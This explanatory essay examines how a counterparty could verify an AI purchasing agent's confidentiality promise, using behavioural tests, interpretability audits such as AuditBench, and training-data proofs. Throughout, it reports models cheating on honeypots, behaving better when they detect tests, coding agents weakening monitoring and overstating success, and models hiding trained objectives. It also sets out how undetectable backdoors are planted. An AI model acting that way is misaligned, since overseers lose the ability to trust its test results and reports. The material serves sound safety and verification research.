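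A small experiment measured one such difference in how often Fable 5.2 cheats. Anthropic says Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable. In the post that describes the misread transcripts, peralice took a honeypot on which Fable 5.2 was known to cheat and added one line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers only one honeypot, which peralice chose because it had looked the most telling. Peralice calls the result very tentative.

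Nobody has shown that leaks follow the same pattern. If they did, the true breach rate would be almost five times the rate in the test, and an agent that barely met the 90% standard in testing would have about a 60% chance of getting through the 90 days without a breach.

However, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that all six models it examined did worse in safety tests than when facing similar decisions in real use. In each long task, the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's objective did change its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect objectives moved the rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest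 for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective.

This might happen to the purchasing agent if a rival asks what other suppliers charge in a conversation that looks staged. The model might use the cost sheet if it thinks the conversation is a test of bargaining skill, but say nothing if it thinks it is a test of discretion. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar split in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with prompts from a safety dataset when its reasoning treated them as tests of capability rather than safety.

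This may also reconcile the OpenAI result with the honeypot. The added line announced a test, but it also mentioned that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which comes close to stating the objective. Other work is just as mixed. A review post, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes an experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which rewriting prompts to look less like tests reduced deception by about 25% on average, so those models too had behaved worse when the prompt looked like a test. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies in which models that mention being tested tend to behave more safely, and one that finds hardly any effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

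A supplier therefore can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount. A bad score could understate the agent's reliability. But a clean score on clause A is especially suspect, because the aim of a leak test is easy to guess. A stranger asking for a planted secret looks like a test of secrecy, and a model that detects this can use those cues to pass.

Discarding the trials in which the model noticed it was being tested would shrink and bias the sample. If this removed 43% of them, the verifier would have to run 100,000 trials to keep 57,000. The remaining trials would also tend to be less tempting, since the temptation often gives a test away. The verifier would also have to know which trials to remove. The usual method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Donnelly and colleagues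 cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A verifier who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

Their own experiment tested whether the internals can fill this gap. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, while keeping any mention of this out of its reasoning. They used the sign to label each conversation, then tested whether several methods of reading the model's activations could recover the label. None did so reliably, even though the model was relying on fairly obvious cues. Anthropic's figure of 43% comes from different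 tools on a different model, so this result doesn't refute it, but it is a reason not to treat such figures as exact. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Tests that differ from the real job

A test can mislead even when the model treats it as real. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* uses the term evaluation-deployment mismatch for a convincing test that simulates a different situation from the one in which the system will be used. For example, the verifier might test an agent while it handles only email, and the manufacturer might later connect it to a shared workspace that the whole purchasing team and two outside contractors can read. If the agent posts a summary of the week's offers there with the cost sheet included, it reveals the costs to all of them, even though nothing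 tempted it to break its commitment.

Tests often differ in length from the work the system will do. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its use inside the company and argued that a test should match both the mix and the length of the model's real work. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Forgetting an instruction is different from breaking a promise for gain, but a resulting leak still harms the supplier. A five-minute trial on the day of the deal is therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave in week ten. OpenAI also built tests from the failures it had observed, and improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

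One remedy is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the opening unchanged and has the new model continue from there. The resulting test lacks most of the cues that mark an invented scenario. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, models could barely tell OpenAI's tests on real conversations from actual use.

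For clause A, the manufacturer could replay its purchasing agent's past conversations with the dummy sheet and the promise added to memory. This would probably be the most realistic test available to the supplier, but at 2,000 relevant conversations every 90 days, the manufacturer would need seven years to accumulate 57,000. Pooling records from many firms would be quicker if they agreed to it, but purchasing conversations contain a lot of information that firms don't share. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether testers without access to private records can use public data instead, but public chats will contain few negotiations over machine parts.

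### What a clean report is worth

Behavioural tests are much better at exposing a bad agent than at certifying a good one. If the purchasing agent leaks in 5% of tempting conversations, 59 independent trials have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it leaks in 1%, the same chance requires 299 trials. A supplier can run that many, and should withdraw or ask for the agent to be fixed if the sheet leaks in any of them. A clean result from 299 trials excludes breach rates above about 1% in conversations like those tested, provided the judge was competent and the model did not behave differently because it recognised the test. That is far too few trials to show that the breach rate is as low as 5.3 in 100,000.

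The same kind of report is much more useful for clause B. Twenty-nine clean runs are feasible, even if each has to simulate several weeks and include a cheaper offer in mid-June. The supplier will also learn by 1 July whether the test result was right.

When the manufacturer or developer sends a report, the supplier should check how many independent situations were tested, as well as how many runs, and ask where the situations came from. Developers train models on tests or similar material, which can raise the score without improving conduct elsewhere. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 did not fake good behaviour on the published prompts of a known experiment, but it did on paraphrases of them. METR interpreted this to mean that training had fitted the model to the published wording.

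This is a strong reason for the supplier to write some of the cases itself and keep them secret until the test. The supplier knows which competitors would want the sheet, what they would ask and which lines would hurt most if disclosed. A few dozen cases from outside the developer's usual repertoire may reveal a weakness that thousands of standard ones miss, so the supplier doesn't need to write 57,000. Once the manufacturer has seen the cases, they are less useful for the next test.

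Audits of real use avoid the problem of staging. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions in which coding agents did ordinary work. A language model judged each session against a detailed rubric, with checks for false alarms in the severe category. In a public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of the agent weakening the monitoring or review of its work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of it overstating its success. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two sets differ in users, tasks and models, so these rates don't show which agents are better. A supplier would want an audit of this manufacturer's agent rather than of agents in general.

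Even an audit that finds no violations can't rule out a low violation rate. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is about three divided by the number of cases checked. Transluce checked 3,671 of its own sessions for weakened monitoring. If 0.0% means there were no severe cases, the upper bound is still about 0.08%, some fifteen times the rate that clause A allows. An audit of the 90 days themselves would also find a leak too late. The supplier would do better to ask how the agent has treated other firms' confidential documents over the past year, though records of the agent's conversations won't show an employee forwarding the file.

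The manufacturer holds those records and benefits if they look good. It can't hand them to the supplier because they contain other firms' secrets, so the audit needs an outsider whom both sides trust. In deciding what to ask for, the supplier can draw on two arrangements that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to find out how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months inside the company, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. A supplier of machine parts won't commission anything on that scale for one contract, but it can insist on the same right for its own auditor. A clean report means little if the manufacturer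 chose which conversations the auditor saw and the auditor can't say so.

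## Inspecting the model's internals

Behavioural tests cover only the conversations that somebody thought to stage. An interpretability audit examines a model's activations or weights for evidence of its dispositions, and might show what the agent would do in other conversations. If an auditor could find the part of the computation that keeps the cost sheet private, the supplier might not need 57,000 trials. The auditor might also catch an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

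### How an auditor would look for clause A

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the text. The auditor starts by recording them, ideally in pairs of conversations. In both conversations, a rival supplier asks to see the price it has to beat, but only one has the note of clause A in the agent's context. The note comes from the manufacturer's memory files, so the auditor needs those as well as the model.

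The next step is to decode the numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that the auditor trains on labelled recordings. If a is the list of activations, the probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and it reports "promise present" when

w · a + b > 0.

A probe is cheap to train, but it may learn nothing more than to recognise the word "confidential".

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features. The auditor works out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is active. For example, one feature might be active whenever the model handles something it learned in confidence. An activation oracle, a more recent tool, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language.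 The auditor can ask it whether the agent is withholding information, but the answer is generated text and may be wrong.

Suppose these tools point to one feature that is active when the note is present and silent when it is absent. That is still only a hypothesis, because a feature can accompany the promise without affecting what the agent sends. The auditor tests it by intervening. If d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the auditor replaces the activations with

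a′ = a − (a · d)d,

which removes the feature, and lets the model carry on from there. Adding a direction instead of removing one is called steering.

To find clause A, the auditor must find an internal feature that tracks the promise and whose removal makes the agent leak. Suppose the agent leaks in 1 of 200 tempting conversations, and in 120 of 200 once the auditor removes the feature. That would be strong evidence, but the auditor should rule out other explanations. Removing a random direction of the same size should keep the leak rate near 1 in 200. The agent should still write sensible emails and place correct orders, because a model damaged by the removal may leak for that reason alone. If the agent also starts giving away the manufacturer's bank details, the auditor has found a feature for general discretion rather than for clause A.

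The feature's activity should also match the terms of the commitment. It should stay active when the rival rephrases the request or writes in German, and become inactive on day 91 or when the supplier releases the agent. A feature that stays active after the deadline may represent "supplier pricing is sensitive", which is close to clause A but isn't the same commitment.

Even a result that passes all these checks shows only that the agent's silence depended on the feature in the conversations the auditor recorded. It does not show whether the feature will be active in week ten, when a colleague asks for a summary of the quarter's offers.

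### AuditBench

The best evidence on how well such audits work comes from games in which researchers hide something in a model and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues established this format in 2025 with *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train it, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four human teams that did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. Such games are hard to repeat because they need skilled auditors who don't already know the answer.

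*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of human teams and tested 56 models instead of one. Each model was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, that had been given one of 14 hidden behaviours. None of these behaviours is a promise to anyone. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

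Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to reveal it. The researchers taught the behaviour through either 3,000 sample conversations demonstrating it, mixed with as many ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents describing the model as having it. The models then often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used examples of evasive answers, and the harsher one, KTO, also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

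The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with its target and write the target's instructions, and in most set-ups it had one more tool. After producing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

| Investigator's tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
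|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods, which don't need access to the model's activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the investigator supplies the first words of the model's answer. "Assisted" means a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. Without that help, the three methods did no better than chat alone.

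White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, helped on some models and hurt on others. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on KTO-trained models. Activation oracles and one form of steering worked best, while sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

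The way a model was trained mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models taught from documents with the milder training, and in 22.2% on models taught from conversations using KTO. On the second group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. To interpret an auditing method's success rate, a supplier therefore needs to know what kind of model it was tested on. Nobody knows which of the four kinds is closest to the model behind the purchasing agent.

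One of the behaviours resembles a breach of clause A because it depends on who is asking. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. With assisted user sampling, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models kept generating messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. An auditor could use the same method on the purchasing agent and check whether one particular rival repeatedly appears in the messages it generates.

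Inspecting the internals did help reveal another behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one model, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government. With activation oracles, it found the behaviour in 14 runs. But it found it in 15 with each of two assisted black-box tools, so an auditor without access to the activations could have done at least as well in this case.

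Often a tool produced the right clue and the investigator failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. When steered towards honesty, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. This is a serious weakness for clause A, because an agent that confesses under steering to planning a leak may have no such plan.

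These success rates could underestimate or overestimate the success rate of a real audit. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably make better use of the clues it finds, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to depend less on assistance. But they also cite evidence that narrow training of this kind leaves readable traces in a model's activations, so a tendency that emerged gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find than one that researchers added in a single step.

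Running such an investigator is cheap. Even at Fable 5.2 prices, writing 25,000 tokens costs one dollar, plus the cost of whatever the agent has to read. Preparing the tools costs more. The researchers used ready-made autoencoders for Llama and still needed several rounds of filtering before an agent could use the output. A manufacturer whose model has no published autoencoder would need someone with access to the weights to train one.

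### A planted fault and a promise that must always hold

An auditor in such a game knows that there is something to find. The supplier doesn't, and will mostly receive reports saying that the auditor found nothing. How much that is worth depends on how often the audit would have caught a real fault. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden disposition to leak, and that nothing else could break clause A. If an audit catches 58% of such faults and never accuses a sound model, a clean report lowers the chance to

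(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

If the audit catches only 22%, the chance falls to about 8%. The supplier wanted 95% confidence in clause A, so only the better audit would be enough, by a small margin.

Repeating the audit does little to expose behaviours that the investigator nearly always misses. If each run had a 22% chance of finding the fault, 16 independent runs would find it at least once about 98% of the time. But 22% is an average, which can include some behaviours that the investigator finds in nearly every run and others that it finds in almost none. With chat alone, the investigator spotted a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. Sixteen runs would also produce up to 160 guesses, and someone would have to check each one. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often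 the investigator would report a fault in a sound model.

As with behavioural tests, exposing a fault is easier than ruling one out, because a single example shows a fault, while confirming clause A means excluding every route to a leak for 90 days. Many of those routes involve no hidden disposition. The agent might believe a forged release, fail to open the note, or paste the sheet into a summary for colleagues. A model with good intentions can make any of these mistakes and would still pass a search for secret objectives.

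A disposition can also stay inactive until particular circumstances arise. In the limitations of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. If the agent would give the sheet only to one competitor who offers one kind of discount, the relevant features may never be active in the auditor's recordings. The disposition would still be in the weights, but the auditor would have to recognise it there without having seen it active.

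### Backdoors that an auditor cannot detect

A hostile developer could make that impossible for some kinds of model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company wants to sell customers a secret way to get approved, so it plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by altering an application very slightly.

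In their definition, honest training produces a classifier h, a program that sorts inputs into two classes. Dishonest training produces a classifier h̃ together with a key. Given any input x, the holder of the key can quickly compute a nearby input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where the two classes are written as 1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell h̃ from h. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, so the definition allows for detection by an impossibly long search.

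Their first theorem covers auditors who can only query the model. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography depends), any training procedure can be given a backdoor that such auditors cannot detect. The construction uses digital signatures. Suppose a classifier decides whether the purchasing agent may release a document. The dishonest developer adds a check that treats part of each incoming email, such as a long reference number, as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier and the agent releases the document. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so running 57 million trials instead of 57,000 would still not expose it.

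An auditor who can read the weights might notice the added check, since this construction does not hide it. But even that auditor could not find an input that triggers it.

The second theorem assumes the auditor can see everything, including the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is drawn at random and never trained. The dishonest developer follows the prescribed training exactly, but draws these weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing this distribution from the proper one is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the network's decision. A proof that the developer ran the right algorithm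 on the right data would expose this only if it also covered the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one other type of single-layer network, under a different hardness assumption. The theorem does not cover language models, which have many layers and adjust all of them in training. The researchers call the second construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights would survive that further training. Unlike the signature version, this construction also lets anyone who sees both an altered input and the original obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

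Training the model a little further may not remove a backdoor, because for every network there is an equivalent one, of similar size and with one more layer, that further training by the standard method leaves unchanged. Averaging the model's output over slightly altered copies of each input neutralises backdoors that rely on small changes to the input. It fails if the attacker can make larger changes, and more averaging makes the model less accurate.

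Backdoors that enter through training data are easier to deal with. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only label training examples cannot install a trigger rule that is hidden in this strong sense. If training on m labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with m such examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient learner, the model won't learn it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was hard enough to be cryptographic.

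The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the rule, and the weights alone do not provide them. The supplier would have no examples until after a leak. Kaneko's result also does not cover cases where a developer writes the backdoor directly into the weights, as in an earlier construction for language models.

The risk is remote for most suppliers. The developer of a widely used model has little to gain from one firm's cost sheet, and the theorems don't imply that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. The risk is higher if the manufacturer itself trained the model or an adapter, because it may benefit from a breach. In that case, no inspection of the finished model can by itself prove that clause A is safe.

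### Relying on an auditor's word

All of this assumes that an auditor has access to the model. The supplier usually doesn't, and neither does a manufacturer that rents the model from a developer. Even the best black-box tools in AuditBench rely on prefilling answers or sampling the user's side of a conversation, which a commercial service need not allow. The developer's published results are of limited help. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because the results depended on internal test software or on settings unavailable to customers. The analysis found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

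So the supplier has to rely on someone with better access, and the level of access varies a great deal. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, three researchers at METR, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. They did not inspect the models' weights, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions.

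Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they did not think Anthropic's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing some examples that the company had left out of the public report, they also concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view, and the supplier could be in the same position if the manufacturer sends it an edited summary of an audit.

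Anthropic has since changed the terms. According to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. But an auditor that is free to publish its conclusions may still have to withhold the evidence for them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

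Readers can see from such a disclosure how much of the verdict they are taking on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should go further and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. Published evidence lets others see which evaluators are competent and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

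Some critics think the problem is a lack of independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority over Anthropic as the company gives it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

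That is a fair objection to treating METR as a regulator, but outside scrutiny can uncover things the company missed, even when the company keeps control. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in good faith and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, staff came across a further set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident.

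Developers hold evidence back because the same access that would reassure a counterparty would also help a competitor. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example, a country refuses inspection for a similar reason. Its weak point is in one of two places, and the enemy would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it would gain by attacking the right one. An attack based on a guess would therefore lose on average, so keeping the location secret helps protect the country.

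DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is a program that discloses private information only to a counterpart running the agreed program. It punishes a counterpart running any other program by choosing the action that limits that counterpart's gains. They prove that this can sustain any feasible outcome in which each side expects at least as much as it could secure against such punishment.

For clause A, the developer could release the weights only to an auditing program that both sides had read and that could output only a verdict. The program might remove the suspected feature, count the leaks and return two numbers to the supplier. The developer would keep its secrets, and the supplier would no longer depend on what an auditor was permitted to publish. The audit would be no more sensitive, so a model with an undetectable backdoor would still pass. The theorem also assumes that a party cannot disclose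 false information, but a developer could give the program a different model, so the supplier would need proof of which weights the program had examined.

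## Disclosing the training data

An auditor who finds nothing in the weights can still ask how the developer trained the model. Small amounts of training data can implant a narrow behaviour that black-box tests miss because few test conversations trigger it. Someone who reads the data may notice the odd examples quickly. Disclosure would also provide examples of inputs that trigger a hidden rule, which the defender in Kaneko's proof lacks.

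To establish clause A from a disclosed dataset, the supplier has to make two inferences. The first is that this data, and nothing else, produced the weights behind the purchasing agent. The second is that data of this kind produces a system that keeps its promises. Researchers have made good progress on the first since 2023. The second depends on how training generalises, and the evidence on that is thinner and mixed.

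### A transcript of the training run

A developer can hand over any set of documents and claim it is the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for the task of catching a false report. It defines a valid protocol as one that very probably accepts an honest report of the dataset that produced a given set of weights, and very probably rejects a report of any other dataset that a cheat could feasibly put together. The obvious protocol, repeating the whole training run and comparing the weights, would take as much computation as the original run. The weights also wouldn't match exactly, because hardware noise makes each run end with slightly different ones.

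In their protocol, the developer instead gives the verifier a training transcript. It contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during the run. The verifier can rerun a few stretches between checkpoints and check whether the resulting weights are close to the reported ones. Two further checks need little enough computation to apply to the whole run.

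The first concerns randomness. Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. A developer who can choose what counts as random could start very near the finished weights, or arrange the examples so that they steer the model towards them. Choi and colleagues therefore derive the randomness from the data. Let H be a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. For training examples d₁ to dₐ, the seed is

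s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where ∘ means joining end to end and r is a number that the developer picks, so that it can run the same experiment more than once. A public random-number generator then turns s into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one example scrambles both. A developer that has trained on secret data therefore has no feasible way to compose an innocent dataset afterwards that would lead to the same weights. The rule would also block the trick of Goldwasser and colleagues, who hid a backdoor in random starting weights, since the developer no longer chooses those.

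The second check uses the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just seen. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. The memorisation score of an example is

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts) − (loss on d),

where W stands for the weights at some checkpoint. In a training run of GPT-2, a small language model, the average score for each stretch of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on it and then faded. The pattern also appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters and grew clearer with size. A checkpoint that the developer has made up doesn't show it. Testing 1% of the examples was enough, and by Choi and colleagues' estimate the new checks cost about 1.3% as much as the training itself, before any reruns.

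These checks caught several kinds of cheating. When the researchers glued the first half of one run to the second half of another, the model's memory of the earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. When they skipped some of the declared examples, the scores gave a good estimate of how many.

Undeclared additions are harder to detect, because a verifier can test for memorisation only of examples it knows about. Choi and colleagues added extra data to one of 18 stretches of the GPT-2 run, in one case 5% from a different source. The memorisation scores looked normal, but the weights had moved suspiciously far in that stretch, and rerunning it exposed the addition. However, each stretch covered about 490 million tokens, so a 5% addition was roughly 25 million tokens. Some of the AuditBench models learned their hidden behaviour from far less text, just 3,000 sample conversations. Choi and colleagues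 accept that their method would miss modest additions in a few stretches and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

This is the worst place for the supplier to have a gap, because clause A depends far more on whether a developer secretly added a few thousand examples of an agent passing documents to a favoured customer than on whether it overstated the size of its dataset.

The protocol also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training rewards the attempts that score well. The seed depends on the whole dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model generates the data during training. This is a serious omission for current models, since Anthropic, for example, uses reinforcement learning to shape Claude's character. The verifier must also see the developer's data, weights and code, so both sides would have to trust the verifier.

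### Recording every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move the record-keeping into the training run. They wanted to help readers of machine-learning papers, who usually can't afford to repeat a large run, but a counterparty has the same problem.

At each training step, the model processes a batch of data, and an optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights, makes a small update. Their system records a hash of the batch, along with compressed sketches of the weights and hashes of the optimiser's internal state from before and after the step. It signs the record and chains it to the previous one, so that any later change to a record would be detectable. A random draw then determines whether the system replays the step from the same batch and compares the results. The developer commits to each record before learning whether the system will replay that step. The system also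 hashes the program that performs each step and measures the program's size, because a developer could otherwise hide training data in the code.

Storing all the weights at every step would be hopelessly slow, which is the reason for the sketch. The system multiplies each table of weights θ by a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns, and keeps a hash of the product θQ. Suppose a developer alters one row of θ by δ. The product stays the same only if

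δQ = 0.

If Q has l columns, any l of its rows are almost certainly linearly independent, so no change to l or fewer weights in the row can satisfy the equation. To alter the row without changing the sketch, a developer would have to change at least l + 1 of its weights.

The record also answers questions about particular texts. For each run of L tokens, t₁ to t_L, the system stores the remainder of

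t₁aᴸ⁻¹ + t₂aᴸ⁻² + … + t_L

after division by a large prime, where a is a fixed number. Anyone with a passage can do the same sum and look for the result. If it is there, the developer trained on the passage (an inclusion query). If it is missing, the declared data did not contain it (an exclusion query).

The supplier could run an exclusion query on its own test cases. A clean leak test is stronger evidence if the developer can show that none of its batches contain those cases. However, the query finds only exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrased honeypot, which has different sums.

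How much protection do the replays give? Let p now stand for the chance that the system replays any given step, and k for the number of bad steps, meaning steps in which the developer did something other than what it declared. If a replay always exposes a bad step, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of steps. At that rate, the chance of replaying at least one bad step is 9.6% if there are 10, 63% if there are 100 and 95% if there are 299. In their experiments, detection rates closely matched the theory, and the system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap data in amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model.

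But they spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes k large. A developer that packed its undeclared data into ten steps would escape detection nine times out of ten. At the batch size of the GPT-2 run described above, ten steps hold about 5 million tokens. The system would have to replay about 26% of all steps to have a 95% chance of catching tampering that brief.

The paper's full proof drops the assumption that a replay always exposes a bad step. A replay compares the sketch, the optimiser's state and one weight chosen at random. Suppose the developer alters only the weights, in a direction the sketch can't see, and leaves the optimiser's state exactly as it should be. Then only the single weight can reveal the change, and it does so with a probability equal to the share of weights altered. If g is the smallest number of weights that such a change can touch, and N is the number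 in the whole model, the guaranteed chance of detection, leaving aside a negligible chance of broken cryptography, falls to

1 − (1 − pg/N)ᵏ.

With g = 100, N = 2 billion and p = 1%, pg/N is one in two billion. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing against the cleverest possible cheat, so reassurance has to come from experiment. Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model on chosen texts while keeping to directions that the sketch should miss. The sketch detected the change in every result they report. This is encouraging, but they tested only one small model and one kind of attack. Ordinary training on undeclared data is easier to catch because it normally disturbs the sketch or the optimiser's state, and the simpler formula holds for it.

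The system adds little computing overhead. Training a model of 2 billion parameters on two graphics processors took at most 19% longer with the system and used at most 11% more memory. The tests covered models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown the same figures for a model close to the size of the leading ones.

The verifier still has to trust the starting model and the program that signs the records. A developer that fine-tunes an existing model starts with the effects of its earlier training, which the record doesn't cover. In the fast version, the signing program runs on the developer's own computers, with its code scrambled to stop the developer from extracting the keys or changing what it does. Liu and Sharma gave an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a valid record, and it failed. They don't claim that the program is fully secure, and a motivated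 developer could spend far longer trying.

The developer has to have both this record and Choi and colleagues' seed in place when training begins. If the developer of the model behind the manufacturer's agent kept no such record, nobody can supply one now.

### Proving every calculation

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't have to guess which training steps to replay. The proof is a short certificate that a computation followed its stated rules, and anyone can check it without seeing the private data used. If even one step broke the rules, the developer can't produce a valid proof of the whole run. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for training deep networks. Generating it took a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models.

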